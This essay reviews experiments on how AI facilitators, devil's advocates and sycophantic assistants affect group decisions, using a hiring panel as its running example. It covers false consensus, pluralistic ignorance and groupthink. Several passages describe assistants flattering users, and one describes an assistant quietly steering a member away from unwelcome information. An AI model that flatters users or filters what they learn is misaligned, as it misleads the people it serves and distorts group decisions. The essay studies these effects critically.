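Unlike a private assistant, a shared assistant can follow the discussion and raise arguments that the group has left out. In *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions*, Vuk, Sarasua and Gilardi (2025) tested such an assistant in two experiments with 1,786 and 2,611 people in Britain. Groups of four or five spent ten minutes in a chatroom discussing whether healthcare should use AI. The researchers had compiled a list of arguments on both sides from a survey of 66 experts. After two, five and eight minutes, the bot compared the conversation with the list and picked a missing argument at random. It posted the argument as a question beginning "Have you considered" and added a short explanation, but didn't ask anyone to respond.

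In the first experiment, groups mentioned an average of 14.7 different arguments without the bot and 16.2 with it, not counting the bot's own messages. In the second, the average was 15.4 without the bot and between 16.2 and 17.4 with it, depending on how the researchers labelled it. The average was highest when they labelled it a moderator. Telling people that it was an AI made no significant difference.

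The bot introduced three arguments per discussion, and groups mentioned about one or two more arguments than they would have without it. Much of the increase may therefore come from people replying to the bot, though Vuk and colleagues also give an example where its message about rare symptoms seems to have prompted new ideas. Either way, people engaged with arguments their group might not otherwise have considered.

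Participants didn't particularly appreciate the bot. It had no effect on how evenly they took part, and in the second experiment they felt they had less opportunity to contribute. Those who had a bot labelled as a moderator also found the discussion less representative of different views. Some of the bot's suggestions didn't fit what people were talking about, and three interruptions are a lot to deal with in ten minutes.

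The bot's method is almost the opposite of sycophancy, because it chose arguments the group had missed rather than ones anyone in it wanted to hear. But it relied on a list that experts had helped compile in advance. Nobody will have such a list for a particular job candidate, and the most important missing argument may depend on a fact that only one panel member knows.

### Whether more sharing leads to better decisions

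An AI facilitator can try to draw out such facts without access to them. *Bringing Everyone to the Table* (Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 281 groups of five. Each group had ten minutes to choose one of three invented cities to host a sporting event. Together, the 30 facts about the cities favoured Eldoron, but those each member saw favoured Myloria. Groups had either no help, a reminder to share information, a sixth participant as facilitator, or GPT-4o as facilitator. Neither kind of facilitator had any of the facts, and their job was to make sure that everyone spoke and to keep track of the pros and cons.

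Groups facilitated by GPT-4o mentioned 2.9 more facts than groups without a facilitator, a moderate to large effect. Every member contributed at least one new fact in 61% of the GPT-4o groups, compared with 39% of the groups without a facilitator. One reason may be that GPT-4o addressed someone by name in 68% of its messages, while human facilitators did so in 25% of theirs.

The groups with GPT-4o didn't make better decisions. Eldoron, the correct city, was chosen by 23% of them and 31% of the groups without help, a difference that could easily be chance. Alsobay and colleagues also worked out what each group would have chosen by adding up the good and bad facts its members mentioned. By that method, 63% of the groups with GPT-4o and 60% of those without help would have chosen Eldoron. Many groups therefore had enough information to choose correctly but still chose the wrong city. Their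 choices followed the facts about Myloria, the initial favourite, more closely than the facts about Eldoron. This fits with Greitemeyer and Schulz-Hardt's finding that people still judge facts by their first preference even when all the facts have been shared.

Córdova and colleagues got a better result with 138 groups of three choosing between candidates for a university post. Their facilitator, built on GPT-5, stepped in only when it judged that this would help. It could summarise the discussion, encourage a quiet member or argue for an alternative when agreement came too quickly. It wrote to everyone in some groups and to each member privately in others. It wasn't told which candidate was best. All three members chose the best candidate in 32.6% of the groups without a facilitator, and in 56.5% of the groups with either kind.

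More sharing explains only part of this. Groups without a facilitator mentioned an average of 1.7 facts about the best candidate that only one member had known, compared with 2.3 in groups with the shared facilitator and 1.9 in groups with the private one. The difference between the private facilitator and no facilitator wasn't significant, but groups with the private facilitator made the right choice as often as those with the shared one. They also spent less time repeating what everyone already knew. Córdova and colleagues suggest that private messages may have helped people take in facts that went against their first preference.

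Part of the improvement may come from greater agreement within groups. A group counted as correct only if all three members chose the best candidate, so a group in which only two did counted as a failure. Groups with a facilitator were much more likely to vote unanimously, and they exchanged about 60% more messages expressing agreement. Some of the extra correct decisions may therefore have come from groups in which most members would have chosen the best candidate without a facilitator. Alsobay and colleagues counted the majority's choice, which didn't require unanimity.

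The two tasks also differed in difficulty. In the choice between cities, every member's information pointed to the same wrong answer, and Schulz-Hardt and colleagues found that such groups almost never find the right one. In the hiring task, the members' information pointed to different candidates, so the groups had a reason to share what they knew. They also knew that the best candidate was the one with the most "exceptional" ratings, so anyone who had heard enough facts could identify that candidate by counting. Members of a real hiring panel have no such rule and must decide for themselves how much two abandoned projects should count against a brilliant interview.

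An assistant that a panel member consults at home has only that member's account of the discussion, but the private facilitator in this experiment followed the whole group's conversation and used it to decide when a member needed a summary, encouragement or a counterargument. People still rated it lower than the shared facilitator on seven of eight measures, and some disliked that it "had different responses for every group member".

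## Overestimating how many others agree

What panel members say in a meeting depends partly on what they think their colleagues already believe. Someone who assumes the others also like the candidate may not give her reasons or ask for theirs, and someone who thinks he is the only doubter may keep quiet. People misjudge their colleagues in both of these ways without AI. An assistant that agrees with each panel member could make either mistake worse, but the experiment that comes closest to testing this found no such effect.

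### The sandwich board experiment

Ross, Greene and House (1977), in *The "False Consensus Effect"*, asked 80 Stanford students to walk around campus for half an hour wearing a sandwich board that read either "Eat at Joe's" or "Repent". The students could refuse without losing their course credit. After deciding privately, they estimated what percentage of students would agree. The 48 who had agreed guessed 62% on average, while the 32 who had refused guessed 33%.

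Ross and colleagues define the false consensus effect as this difference between the two groups, in which people who make a choice think it is more common than people who make the opposite choice do. The effect can occur without anyone overestimating how many others agree with them. Most of the overestimation here came from the students who refused, who thought that 67% would refuse when only 40% did. The other 60% agreed, and their estimate was almost exactly right. Among students asked to wear the "Eat at Joe's" board, 70% agreed, but those who agreed guessed only 61%.

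Sometimes both sides overestimate how many others are like them. The blog Data Colada gives an example in which 42% of people had bought laundry detergent. Buyers thought 69% of others had, and non-buyers thought only 29% had.

The effect is well established. A 1985 meta-analysis of 115 tests found that it was moderate in size, according to Zubrod, Berkessel and Kolozsvári in *False Consensus Effect*. Ross and colleagues suggested that it arises partly because people mostly know others like themselves and find their own choice easier to imagine than the alternative. People may also fill in the details of a vague situation in their own way, then assume that everyone else faces the same situation. For example, a student who pictured classmates jeering at the sandwich board would refuse to wear it and expect others to refuse too.

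*Differential construal and the false consensus effect* supports this last explanation, because the effect was larger for questions that left more room for interpretation. "Abrasive" can be interpreted in many ways, so a panel member who remembers the candidate being blunt with a rude interviewer may expect her colleagues to forgive it, without realising that one of them is thinking of how the candidate spoke to the receptionist.

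The students who refused also drew stronger conclusions about the personality of someone who had worn the board than about someone who had refused. If this happens on a panel, a member who expects everyone to agree with her may attribute a colleague's objection to his character and give less thought to whether he is right about the candidate.

### When it makes sense to generalise from yourself

In *A message from psychologists to economists* (1999), the psychologist Robyn Dawes argues that much of this is reasonable. He imagines two people who each draw one chip from a bag containing an unknown mix of blue and red, and one gets blue while the other gets red. They should now give different estimates of how many chips are blue. If one chip gave them no information, neither would the next, and no sample could ever change their minds. A person's own choice is likewise a sample of one from the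 population.

Krueger and Clement (1994), in *The Truly False Consensus Effect*, give the formula. If every possible share of blue chips is equally likely at the start, and *k* of the *n* chips drawn are blue, the best estimate of the share of blue chips is

(*k* + 1) / (*n* + 2)

After one blue chip this is 2/3, and after one red chip it is 1/3. The students' guesses of 62% and 33% are close to what people should guess if they know only their own choice.

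Generalising from oneself can also make people's guesses about others more accurate. Dawes describes an experiment in which students in Oregon guessed how most Berkeley students had answered items from a personality questionnaire. They tended to be accurate when they guessed that the majority had answered as they did, and not at all accurate when they guessed that the majority had answered differently.

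But people usually know more than their own choice, and Krueger and Clement found that they make too little use of this other information. In one experiment, 122 students estimated how many adults would agree with each of 40 statements about themselves, such as "I like poetry". The students still showed the bias after being warned about it, after seeing the correct answer to each question, and after both. In another, 222 students read about the sandwich board study and then learned that 20 randomly chosen participants had all agreed to wear the board. Those who would have worn it guessed that 67% of students had agreed, and those who would have refused guessed 52%. Given what they knew about the 20 participants, their own choice should have shifted their guesses by less than 5 points, not 15. Dawes accepts that giving your own response more weight than another person's is a real error.

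So a supporter and an opponent of the candidate can expect different things of the panel before the meeting without either being irrational. It is more worrying if their expectations still differ after they have heard from their colleagues, or if they have mistaken something else for a colleague's opinion.

### When everyone doubts in private

Pluralistic ignorance is close to the reverse of false consensus, because people underestimate how many others share their view. It occurs when most members of a group privately reject a view but each thinks the others accept it. Suppose four of the five panel members have doubts about the candidate, but each has heard the others call her "fine" and concludes that he is the only one.

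As Ross and colleagues pointed out, both errors can occur at once. Suppose 80% of a large department have doubts about a new head. The doubters guess that 30% of the department feel as they do, and the supporters guess that 10% have doubts. The doubters' estimate is higher, which is the false consensus effect as Ross and colleagues define it. Yet both groups greatly underestimate how common doubt is. If they then settled on 20%, the gap between their guesses would disappear, but they would still be badly wrong.

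### How an assistant could contribute

A panel member might treat her assistant's agreement as a sample of opinion, even though an assistant that would have agreed with anyone provides no evidence about what her colleagues think. By Krueger and Clement's formula, a supporter who knows only her own view should expect about 67% of people to agree with her. If she counts the assistant as a second person, this rises to 75%. If she asks ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini and all three agree, it rises to 83%. If an opponent counts his assistants' agreement in the same way, the two members' estimates of support for the candidate will be 50 points apart with one assistant each and 67 points apart with three, when they should be 33 points apart.

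An assistant could also have this effect by never mentioning that others might see the candidate differently. The closest evidence comes from social media. Zubrod and colleagues describe a 2021 experiment in which news feeds that matched people's attitudes led them to overestimate public support for their views, especially when the feeds showed plenty of agreement and "likes". People who were very interested in the topic were more sceptical. The comparison with assistants is loose because likes, unlike a chatbot's replies, appear to come from other people.

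If several members repeat points they got from the same model during the meeting, a member who was about to make those points may also conclude that her view is widely held, even if her colleagues don't find the points very persuasive.

Sycophantic assistants could either reduce or increase pluralistic ignorance. A doubter whose assistant tells him that his concerns are reasonable has less reason to think that nobody else shares them. But if he writes that everyone seems keen and he would rather not make trouble, the assistant may tell him that going along is sensible. Members might also ask for help wording supportive comments, and then sound more enthusiastic than they are. This would give other doubters even more reason to think they were alone.

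### Paid guesses about other people

The most direct evidence comes from Conlon and Schwardmann, who also asked their participants to guess what others had chosen. For example, after deciding how much of $3 to send to a stranger, people guessed what percentage of participants had sent more than $1.50. They could earn 25 cents if one randomly selected guess was within five percentage points of the truth. The table shows the differences, in standard deviations, between people who had leaned in opposite directions.

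| | Their own choices | Their guesses about others |
|---|---|---|
| Gap without AI | 1.03 | 0.55 |
| Change after the ordinary chatbot | −0.22 | −0.07 to −0.11 |
| Change after the more sycophantic chatbot | No significant change | No significant change |

The gap of 0.55 without AI is the usual false consensus effect. After a conversation with the ordinary chatbot, the gap was 0.11 smaller in an analysis adjusting for differences between tasks and between people. Without this adjustment, it was only 0.07 smaller, which is marginally significant. If the standard deviation of people's guesses were 25 percentage points, the gap would have been about 14 points without AI and 11 or 12 with the ordinary chatbot.

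The more sycophantic chatbot didn't change the gap. It made people surer that their own leaning was right, but apparently didn't make them think more people agreed with them. This counts against the idea that people treat a chatbot's agreement as another person's opinion.

To measure how much difference another person's opinion makes, Krueger and Clement asked 97 students how many people would agree that "Criticism or scolding hurts me terribly". Students who agreed gave estimates 20 points higher than those who didn't. Among students who then learned that one other student had given the same answer as they had, the gap was 31 points. A single stranger's agreement seems to have widened the gap by about half. An increase that large would have been easy to detect in Conlon and Schwardmann's much larger experiment. But the tasks were quite different, and a chatbot that discusses a decision for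 three minutes may not seem to have an opinion at all.

After ordinary advice, participants' guesses about others may have converged simply because they kept generalising from their own choices, which had become more moderate. Without AI, the gap in guesses was about half the gap in choices. When the gap in choices shrank by 0.22, the gap in guesses should therefore have shrunk by about 0.11 even if nobody had learned anything about other people. The estimated reductions were 0.07 and 0.11, which leaves little to be explained by Conlon and Schwardmann's suggestion that participants saw the chatbot as informative about what others would choose.

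Convergence also doesn't show that the guesses became more accurate, because it measures how close the two sides' guesses are to each other, not to what people really chose. Suppose one side guesses that 70% of people would give money and the other guesses 50%, and that after advice they guess 65% and 55%. If the true figure is 60%, both sides have improved. If it is 80%, the first side's guess is now 5 points further off and the second's is 5 points closer, but both are still much too low.

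These guesses were about strangers taking an online survey. Panel members know their colleagues and can watch their faces when the candidate's name comes up, so they can base their guesses on more than their own view. They may also want more strongly to believe that people they respect agree with them. A brief search found no other experiment that measures people's estimates of how many others agree with them after sycophantic advice.

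### Asking an AI what the group thinks

A panel member might also ask an assistant directly how her colleagues are likely to see the candidate. If the assistant simulates their discussion to answer, it may predict too much agreement. Shao (2026), in *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, used records of 100 online groups that had discussed a logic puzzle. Players saw four cards, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other, and had to say which ones they would turn over to check that every card with a vowel has an even number on the back. The correct answer is every card showing a vowel or an odd number, but most people get it wrong. For each group, Shao set up one AI agent per member, gave it the answer that member had chosen before the discussion, and had the agents discuss the puzzle.

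Of the 45 human groups in which every member spoke, 51% reached full agreement, compared with 85% of the matching AI groups when DeepSeek's model ran in chat mode and 96% in reasoning mode. Only 24% of all 100 human groups reached full agreement, but that figure exaggerates the difference because about a fifth of the people never posted a message, and their original answers could prevent a consensus. Shao chose to focus on the 45 groups after seeing the results, but a different correction covering 98 groups gave almost the same gap.

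The AI groups' agreement was a poor guide to whether they were right. Shao reran the puzzle, replacing the letters and numbers with words such as "maple" and "lantern" so that the model couldn't simply recognise it. In reasoning mode, 99% of the groups reached full agreement, and 74% of all the groups agreed on a wrong answer.

In chat mode, with the original cards and a fixed number of rounds, 87% of groups agreed when the agents could see each other's messages and 31% when they couldn't. In reasoning mode, 91% agreed even when they couldn't. Shao therefore warns against treating the result as simply a group version of sycophancy.

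A hiring decision has no correct answer of this kind, and an AI may then underestimate how much people will agree. Shao also simulated five classroom groups in Japan, 20 people in total, that had discussed the ethics of using AI in hiring. The simulated groups converged less than the real ones. Five groups are far too few to settle the question, but the result is a reason not to correct AI predictions as if they always overestimated agreement.

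Shao tested simulated discussions, and a model that only predicts or summarises a group's views might make different errors. If a member has overestimated her colleagues' support, a private assistant that relies on her account may repeat her mistake, and she may take this as confirmation. A shared assistant that can read the whole discussion will still miss what people chose not to write. If four doubters have all called the candidate "fine", even an accurate summary will make the panel appear to approve of her.

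## Dissent and groupthink

Each of the four doubters who call the candidate "fine" has decided alone not to object, so nobody has to silence them. Irving Janis included this kind of silence in his theory of groupthink, a word that many people now use for almost any bad group decision. Assistants that affirm everyone could worsen groupthink by making a panel surer of its plan, but they could also make a doubter sure enough to speak up. Most experiments on AI and dissent have instead tested AI that disagrees with people on purpose. These experiments still help show what a group gains and loses when somebody objects.

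### Janis's theory

Janis introduced the term "groupthink" in a 1971 magazine article and chose it to sound like George Orwell's "doublethink". He studied American foreign policy failures, including the lack of preparation for the attack on Pearl Harbor, the failed landing of anti-Castro rebels at the Bay of Pigs in Cuba, and the escalation of the Vietnam War. He concluded that members of a close-knit group under stress can come to care more about agreeing with each other than about examining their plans.

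According to Aldag (2022), in *Groupthink*, Janis thought that a group had to be at least moderately cohesive for groupthink to occur, but that cohesion alone wasn't enough. He thought the risk was higher if the group was cut off from outsiders, if its leader pushed a favourite option, if it had no habit of making decisions methodically, or if its members had similar backgrounds and beliefs. Stress also raised the risk, for example when the group faced a serious threat and saw little hope of finding a better solution than the leader's, or when its members had lost confidence after recent failures.

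Under these conditions, Janis expected eight symptoms. Members believe that the group can't fail and that its cause is moral. They explain away warnings and stereotype their opponents. They put pressure on anyone who dissents, keep their own doubts to themselves (self-censorship), and take the resulting silence for agreement (the illusion of unanimity). Some act as what Janis called "mindguards" and shield the group from unwelcome information.

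The group then decides badly. It considers only a few options, ignores new information about the risks of its first choice, and doesn't reconsider the advantages of the options it rejected. It makes little use of experts and has no plan in case things go wrong.

Janis wanted to see practically all the symptoms of groupthink, along with the conditions and the faulty decision-making, before he applied the term, and he had extremely stressful decisions in mind. An ordinary hiring panel wouldn't qualify just because it agreed too easily. It might come closer if the department had lost two managers in a year and the director had already announced her favourite candidate.

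### How the theory has fared

Aldag, a management scholar who has criticised groupthink theory with his colleague Sally Fuller since 1993, thinks it has hardly any support. In an experiment from 2000, Won-Woo Park tested 23 of the theory's predictions on groups that acted out a decision. The results significantly supported only two, went significantly in the opposite direction for seven, and showed no clear effect for the other 14. Park called the theory partly correct, which Aldag considers far too generous.

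The role of cohesion looks especially doubtful. In a 1986 study that Aldag describes, more cohesive groups had less self-censorship, more dissent and a wider choice of alternatives, the opposite of what Janis expected. People may simply find it easier to disagree with colleagues they trust. If so, sycophantic assistants could weaken dissent by replacing some of the conversations through which colleagues build that trust.

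Evidence from historical records is also mixed. In 1979, Philip Tetlock analysed public statements by American leaders whom Janis had classed as victims of groupthink. These leaders described the issues more simplistically than other leaders and spoke more favourably of the United States and its allies, but did not stereotype their opponents more. James Esser and a colleague later analysed 88 statements from the official report on the Challenger space shuttle disaster, which people often call a classic case of groupthink. They found little evidence of a cohesive group, a biased leader or members with similar backgrounds.

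Some reviewers are less negative than Aldag. Esser (1998), in *Alive and Well after 25 Years*, reviewed the historical cases and laboratory tests and concluded that groupthink theory had been a valuable source of research ideas. This is a much weaker claim than saying the theory is correct. Turner and Pratkanis (1998), in *Twenty-Five Years of Groupthink Theory and Research*, discussed how researchers had responded to the evidence and noted the irony that people had accepted a warning about conformity without questioning it.

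Researchers have also run surprisingly few tests of groupthink. The Montgomery College textbook chapter *Groupthink* counts fewer than two dozen studies of groupthink itself between 1972 and 1998. *Diverse Perspectives on the Groupthink Theory* (Rose, 2011) found that researchers had adequately tested only a few of the model's 24 variables.

Aldag accepts that people hide their doubts to keep the peace, and points out that psychologists had shown this before Janis, in work on pluralistic ignorance and conformity. But evidence is lacking for the ideas that the symptoms of groupthink occur together and that cohesion causes them. It therefore makes more sense to ask how an assistant would affect each symptom than whether it would cause groupthink.

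### The eight symptoms

The table gives the most likely effect of private assistants that affirm each member. These are predictions from evidence on individuals, because nobody seems to have measured the symptoms of groupthink in groups whose members had consulted such assistants.

| Symptom | Likely effect | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Illusion of invulnerability | Worse | Members who are surer of their choice see less need to plan for failure. |
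| Belief in the group's morality | Slightly worse | Affirmation can make people feel more in the right, though the experiments concerned their own conduct and not a group's. |
| Explaining away warnings | Worse | The assistant supplies reasons why a warning doesn't matter. |
| Stereotyping opponents | Slightly worse | The assistant rarely brings up the other side's point of view. |
| Pressure on dissenters | Unclear | Supporters may push harder, but a dissenter may also be harder to push. |
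| Self-censorship | Better | A doubter whose assistant agrees with him has more reason to speak. |
| Illusion of unanimity | Better, if a doubter speaks | One open objection is enough to show that the group isn't unanimous. |
| Mindguards | Worse | An assistant can steer a member away from bad news without anyone noticing. |

The first four symptoms concern what members believe about themselves, their plan and their opponents. Affirmation probably does the most harm there, though how much depends on the assistant. The ordinary chatbot in the decision tasks also raised points against the user's leaning, so a panel using such assistants might take warnings more seriously than a panel using none.

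In Janis's examples, mindguards are people, such as a chair who hears about the candidate's abandoned projects and asks the member who knows about them not to mention them. An assistant that advises that member to ignore the matter as gossip has the same effect on the panel, although its purpose isn't to protect agreement. The assistant's influence may be harder to correct, because a colleague might overhear the chair but won't see the chat.

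Affirmation could reduce self-censorship and the illusion of unanimity by encouraging doubters, but only if someone in the group has doubts. On a panel whose members all like the candidate, it makes the first four symptoms worse without providing this benefit. A shared assistant that sides with the majority would not provide it either, because it would add to the pressure on doubters.

### What one ally can do

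Solomon Asch's conformity experiments of the 1950s provide the best reason to think that affirmation could help a dissenter. A student sat with a group and judged which of three lines was as long as a fourth. The others were working for Asch, and on most rounds they all gave the same wrong answer aloud. People who judged the lines alone almost never made a mistake, but those who faced the unanimous majority went along with it in about a third of their answers.

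Students went along with the majority only about a quarter as often when one other person in the room gave the right answer. They also became much more independent when the other dissenter's answer was further from the truth than the majority's. So breaking the majority's unanimity seems to have mattered a great deal, whether or not anyone shared the student's own view.

A private assistant is a weaker kind of ally, because it isn't in the room when the panel member has to speak. In one of Asch's variations, which is closer to this situation, the ally answered correctly for a while and then left, saying he had an appointment. People conformed more after he left, but less than they did when an ally stayed and switched to the majority's side. Support from an assistant the evening before might therefore still help, though probably less than support from a colleague at the table.

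Another difference is that Asch's ally had looked at the lines, whereas the assistant has never met the candidate. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, the more sycophantic chatbot made people surer of their leaning without making them think more people shared it. A doubter might likewise become more confident but still feel alone.

The greatest benefit may come after the first doubter speaks, because he then becomes a real ally for the second. Suppose that two of the five panel members have doubts, that each has a 30% chance of raising them unprompted, and that if only one does, the other joins in 80% of the time. The panel then hears from at least one doubter 51% of the time and from both 43% of the time. If affirmation raises the 30% to 50%, these figures rise to 75% and 65%. The percentages are invented, but they show how a modest increase in each person's willingness to speak could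 make the panel much more likely to learn that it is split.

A sycophantic assistant encourages mistaken doubters as readily as correct ones. That may not matter much, because groups in the hidden-profile experiments did better when their members disagreed, even if all of them were wrong. The assistant also encourages the majority, who may then dismiss the doubters more quickly. An experiment could test which effect is larger by giving affirming assistants to only the dissenter, only the majority, or both, but nobody seems to have done this.

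### Supportive and contrarian teammates

Yan, Han and colleagues (2025), in *The Social Blindspot in Human–AI Collaboration*, tested how agreeable and disagreeable AI members affect a group discussion. They put 905 people into 572 groups of three and gave each group ten minutes to chat by text. Some groups ranked items by how useful they would be after a plane crash in a frozen wilderness, some discussed whom a self-driving car should save, and some invented a film plot. Each person did the task alone before and after the discussion.

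In many of the groups, one or two of the three members were AI agents with names like Kevin and Stuart. The supportive agents encouraged people, agreed with them and helped the group reach consensus. The contrarian agents questioned assumptions and argued against whatever the group was settling on. The participants didn't know that AI was involved and could barely tell the agents from people. They identified 31% of their AI teammates as AI, but also took 28% of their human teammates for AI.

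The table compares each type of group with groups of three people, in standard deviations. The second column is psychological safety, or how safe people felt taking risks and raising problems in the group. The third is discussion quality, scored by two trained raters who didn't know which groups included AI.

| Group | Psychological safety | Discussion quality | Individual improvement on the survival task |
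|---|---|---|---|
| Two people, one supportive AI | No clear change | +0.59 | No clear change |
| Two people, one contrarian AI | −0.67 | −0.86 | +0.85 |
| One person, two supportive AIs | No clear change | No clear change | +0.62 |
| One person, two contrarian AIs | −0.88 | No clear change | No clear change |

In the experiment, adding one contrarian agent to a team made people feel less safe and think worse of the discussion. They thought better of the discussion when the agent was supportive. This is some evidence that an agreeable shared assistant would make meetings more pleasant. But supportive agents didn't make people feel safer, so the experiment provides no evidence that friendliness alone would get a dissenter to speak up.

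The discussions with higher ratings may not have led to better decisions. Only the survival task had an expert answer to compare against, and on that task people improved more after arguing with one contrarian than after talking to two other people. The ratings also partly reflected harmony, because the criteria included how well members engaged with each other and brought their ideas together, which is harder when someone keeps objecting. Ratings were also lower when the AI's own messages contained less positive emotion.

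However, the experiment doesn't show that contrarians improve decisions either, because Yan and colleagues measured how much individuals improved and the groups didn't submit a decision. The pattern is also hard to explain. If disagreement helped people think, two contrarians might have helped too, and if the AI simply knew more about survival, one supportive agent should have been useful. With so many comparisons, it would be unwise to rely heavily on any one of them.

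Other experiments also suggest that people are poor judges of whether their discussion went well. Córdova and colleagues tested an AI facilitator that improved groups' decisions, but people in groups with and without it gave similar answers when asked how well the discussion had flowed and whether the group had pooled its information.

### AI as devil's advocate

A common remedy for groupthink is a devil's advocate, who argues against the group's preferred option whether or not they believe the argument. When a person plays this role, the arguments are less persuasive because colleagues know the advocate doesn't mean them, and the advocate may worry about becoming unpopular. An AI has no popularity to lose, but it isn't clear that people find its objections any more sincere.

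Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil’s Advocate*, tested an LLM devil's advocate with 350 people in 120 groups, most of them groups of three. The groups read profiles of criminal defendants and predicted whether each would reoffend within two years. Members first made their own predictions, then saw the prediction of a computer model, RiskComp, discussed the case and voted. The researchers had deliberately trained RiskComp on biased data, which made it particularly inaccurate for Black defendants with few previous crimes.

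Some groups had no devil's advocate. In the others, a chatbot built on GPT-3.5 argued against either the majority's first opinion or RiskComp's prediction. It either posted three short criticisms at the start or replied throughout the discussion whenever someone defended the view it opposed.

Arguing against the majority had no significant effect. Only the version that argued against RiskComp throughout the discussion significantly improved accuracy, by 0.135 standard deviations, or at most about 7 percentage points. This gain was only just significant (p = 0.047) and, with four versions to compare, could easily be due to chance. It also came mainly from the kinds of cases RiskComp had been trained on. Accuracy did not reliably improve for the defendants RiskComp was most often wrong about.

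Although these groups were more accurate, their members rated their own performance lower than people in any other condition did, at an average of 4.1 out of 5. They rated the usefulness of their teammates' input at 3.8, compared with 4.4 in groups without a devil's advocate. Chiang and colleagues suggest that constant argument created discord even as it helped. An organisation that chose its AI tools by asking employees how meetings had gone might well reject the devil's advocate.

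The AI may have failed to sway majorities for technical reasons. GPT-3.5, an old model, sometimes repeated itself, and one participant told the others to "let the devil dance by its own". Only 17 groups had the version that argued against the majority throughout, so the experiment could have missed a useful effect. The newer model that Córdova and colleagues used as a facilitator improved decisions, but playing devil's advocate was only one of its three jobs, so the improvement can't be credited to its dissent.

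Arguing against a computer's advice is an interesting idea for a panel whose members have consulted sycophantic assistants, but it would be hard to apply. Each group in the experiment saw a single prediction, so the devil's advocate knew what to argue against. On a panel of five, each member's private assistant may have given different advice, and the panel won't know what it was unless the members share it.

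### Speaking for a junior member

People who disagree with a group often risk more than losing the argument. In *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025) studied groups in which one junior employee faced three seniors. They recruited 48 people in South Korea for 12 groups, which decided whom to promote and which contractor to hire. The instructions encouraged the seniors to choose the safe option and the junior to choose the ambitious one. The junior also believed that a quarter of the payment depended on the seniors' opinion of them, although everyone received the same amount.

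Each group did one task without AI and one with a chatbot that posted a gentle counterargument after about every eight messages. Both juniors and seniors were more satisfied with the discussion and its outcome with the chatbot. Juniors' satisfaction with the outcome rose from 4.1 to 5.0 on a seven-point scale. Their psychological safety rose from 3.7 to 4.1, but this increase wasn't significant, and their score remained far below the seniors' score of about 6.

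The interviews hint at Asch's ally effect. One junior participant felt that "it wasn't just me who had a different opinion". A senior participant, however, found the chatbot useful at first but increasingly ignored it.

*Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger experiment by the same researchers, with 96 people in 24 groups. In half the groups, the junior could send the chatbot private messages, which it reworded and posted as its own. The chatbot also kept posting its own counterarguments, so that nobody could tell which points came from the junior. The seniors didn't know about the private messages. The table gives the juniors' average scores, out of seven except in the last row.

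| Juniors' experience | Without AI | AI argues by itself | AI also passes on the junior's views |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychological safety | 4.25 | 4.08 | 3.17 |
| Feeling marginalised | 3.46 | 2.92 | 4.42 |
| Satisfaction with the discussion | 3.79 | 4.92 | 2.92 |
| Characters typed | 578 | 535 | 709 |

The researchers expected the hidden channel to make juniors feel safer, but juniors felt less safe, more marginalised and less influential. They wrote somewhat more, though this increase wasn't significant after a correction for multiple comparisons. The interviews suggest why they felt worse. Several juniors watched the chatbot post their argument and saw the seniors ignore it. One senior said, "It's an AI, so I just kind of ignored it." Juniors also had to wait for the chatbot's turn, and sometimes the conversation had moved on by then.

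These results come from only 12 juniors in each AI condition. The 12 groups in which the chatbot argued by itself also appear to be the same as in the earlier paper, since the juniors' safety scores and several quotations match. The later paper therefore doesn't independently confirm that counterarguments raise satisfaction. If the groups are the same, the juniors with the hidden channel must have averaged about 4.8 for psychological safety without AI, compared with 3.7 for the others. Their scores may have fallen so steeply partly because they started unusually high.

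Neither form of AI appears to have given the juniors much power over the outcome. Across the experiment, the groups' final decisions matched the seniors' preference about 80% of the time. The tasks had no correct answer, so this doesn't mean the groups chose badly, but it explains why one junior thought they might as well have decided without the AI.

Lee and colleagues found that participants preferred AI that supported people to AI that replaced them. If a private assistant helped a junior to word an objection clearly and the junior then raised it, seniors would not dismiss the point for coming from a machine. But the junior would be exposed to the seniors' disapproval, which the hidden channel was meant to prevent. An assistant that only told the junior they were right might lead them to underestimate that risk.

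## Mathematical models of advised people who influence one another

An assistant can change both the view a panel member brings to a meeting and how firmly she holds it. Once members influence one another, these changes interact in ways that can be hard to predict. For example, assistants that make every member more moderate can still leave the panel more divided. Mathematical models make such results easy to see, but they show only what follows from their assumptions, and few of their numbers come from measurements of people.

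### A meeting in one equation

In 1990, the sociologist Noah Friedkin and his colleague Eugene Johnsen published a model in which people partly average the opinions they hear and partly hold on to the opinion they started with. In its simplest form, everyone listens equally to everyone, and each member ends up at

final view = λ × initial view + (1 − λ) × group average

Lambda (λ) stands for stubbornness. Someone with a λ of 1 never changes their opinion, while a group whose members all have a λ of 0 reaches complete agreement.

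Suppose three panel members who lean towards hiring have views of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, on a scale that now runs from −1 (certainly reject) to +1 (certainly hire). If λ is 0.3, the least keen member ends at 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.34, and the others end at 0.40 and 0.46. The average is still 0.4, but the range has shrunk from 0.4 to 0.12. Whenever members are equally stubborn and equally influential, discussion preserves the average and shrinks the range to λ times its initial size.

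The model is crude, but it has better support than most other models of opinion change. *Countering Election Sway* (2025) cites Friedkin and Francesco Bullo's view that no other such model has gone through a consistent series of experiments on people. *Dynamics of opinion polarization* (Biondi, Boldrini and colleagues, 2022) calls it one of the few validated on small and medium-sized groups.

In this model, assistants can multiply each member's initial view by a number c, which is above 1 if they make people more extreme and below 1 if they make people more moderate. They can also raise λ by making people surer of themselves. The table shows the results for the like-minded panel and for a mixed one with views of −0.6, 0 and 0.6.

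| Panel and assistants | c | λ | Final average | Final range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like-minded, no assistants | 1 | 0.3 | 0.40 | 0.12 |
| Like-minded, views strengthened | 1.25 | 0.3 | 0.50 | 0.15 |
| Like-minded, views strengthened and hardened | 1.25 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Mixed, no assistants | 1 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.36 |
| Mixed, views moderated | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.32 |
| Mixed, views moderated and hardened | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.54 |

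In the last row, the assistants bring the two camps closer together before the meeting, but the members then yield less to one another, so they end up further apart than they would have without advice. The final range is c × λ times the initial range. If λ rises from 0.3 to 0.5, the assistants would have to shrink everyone's views by 40% to leave the panel as divided as it would have been without them.

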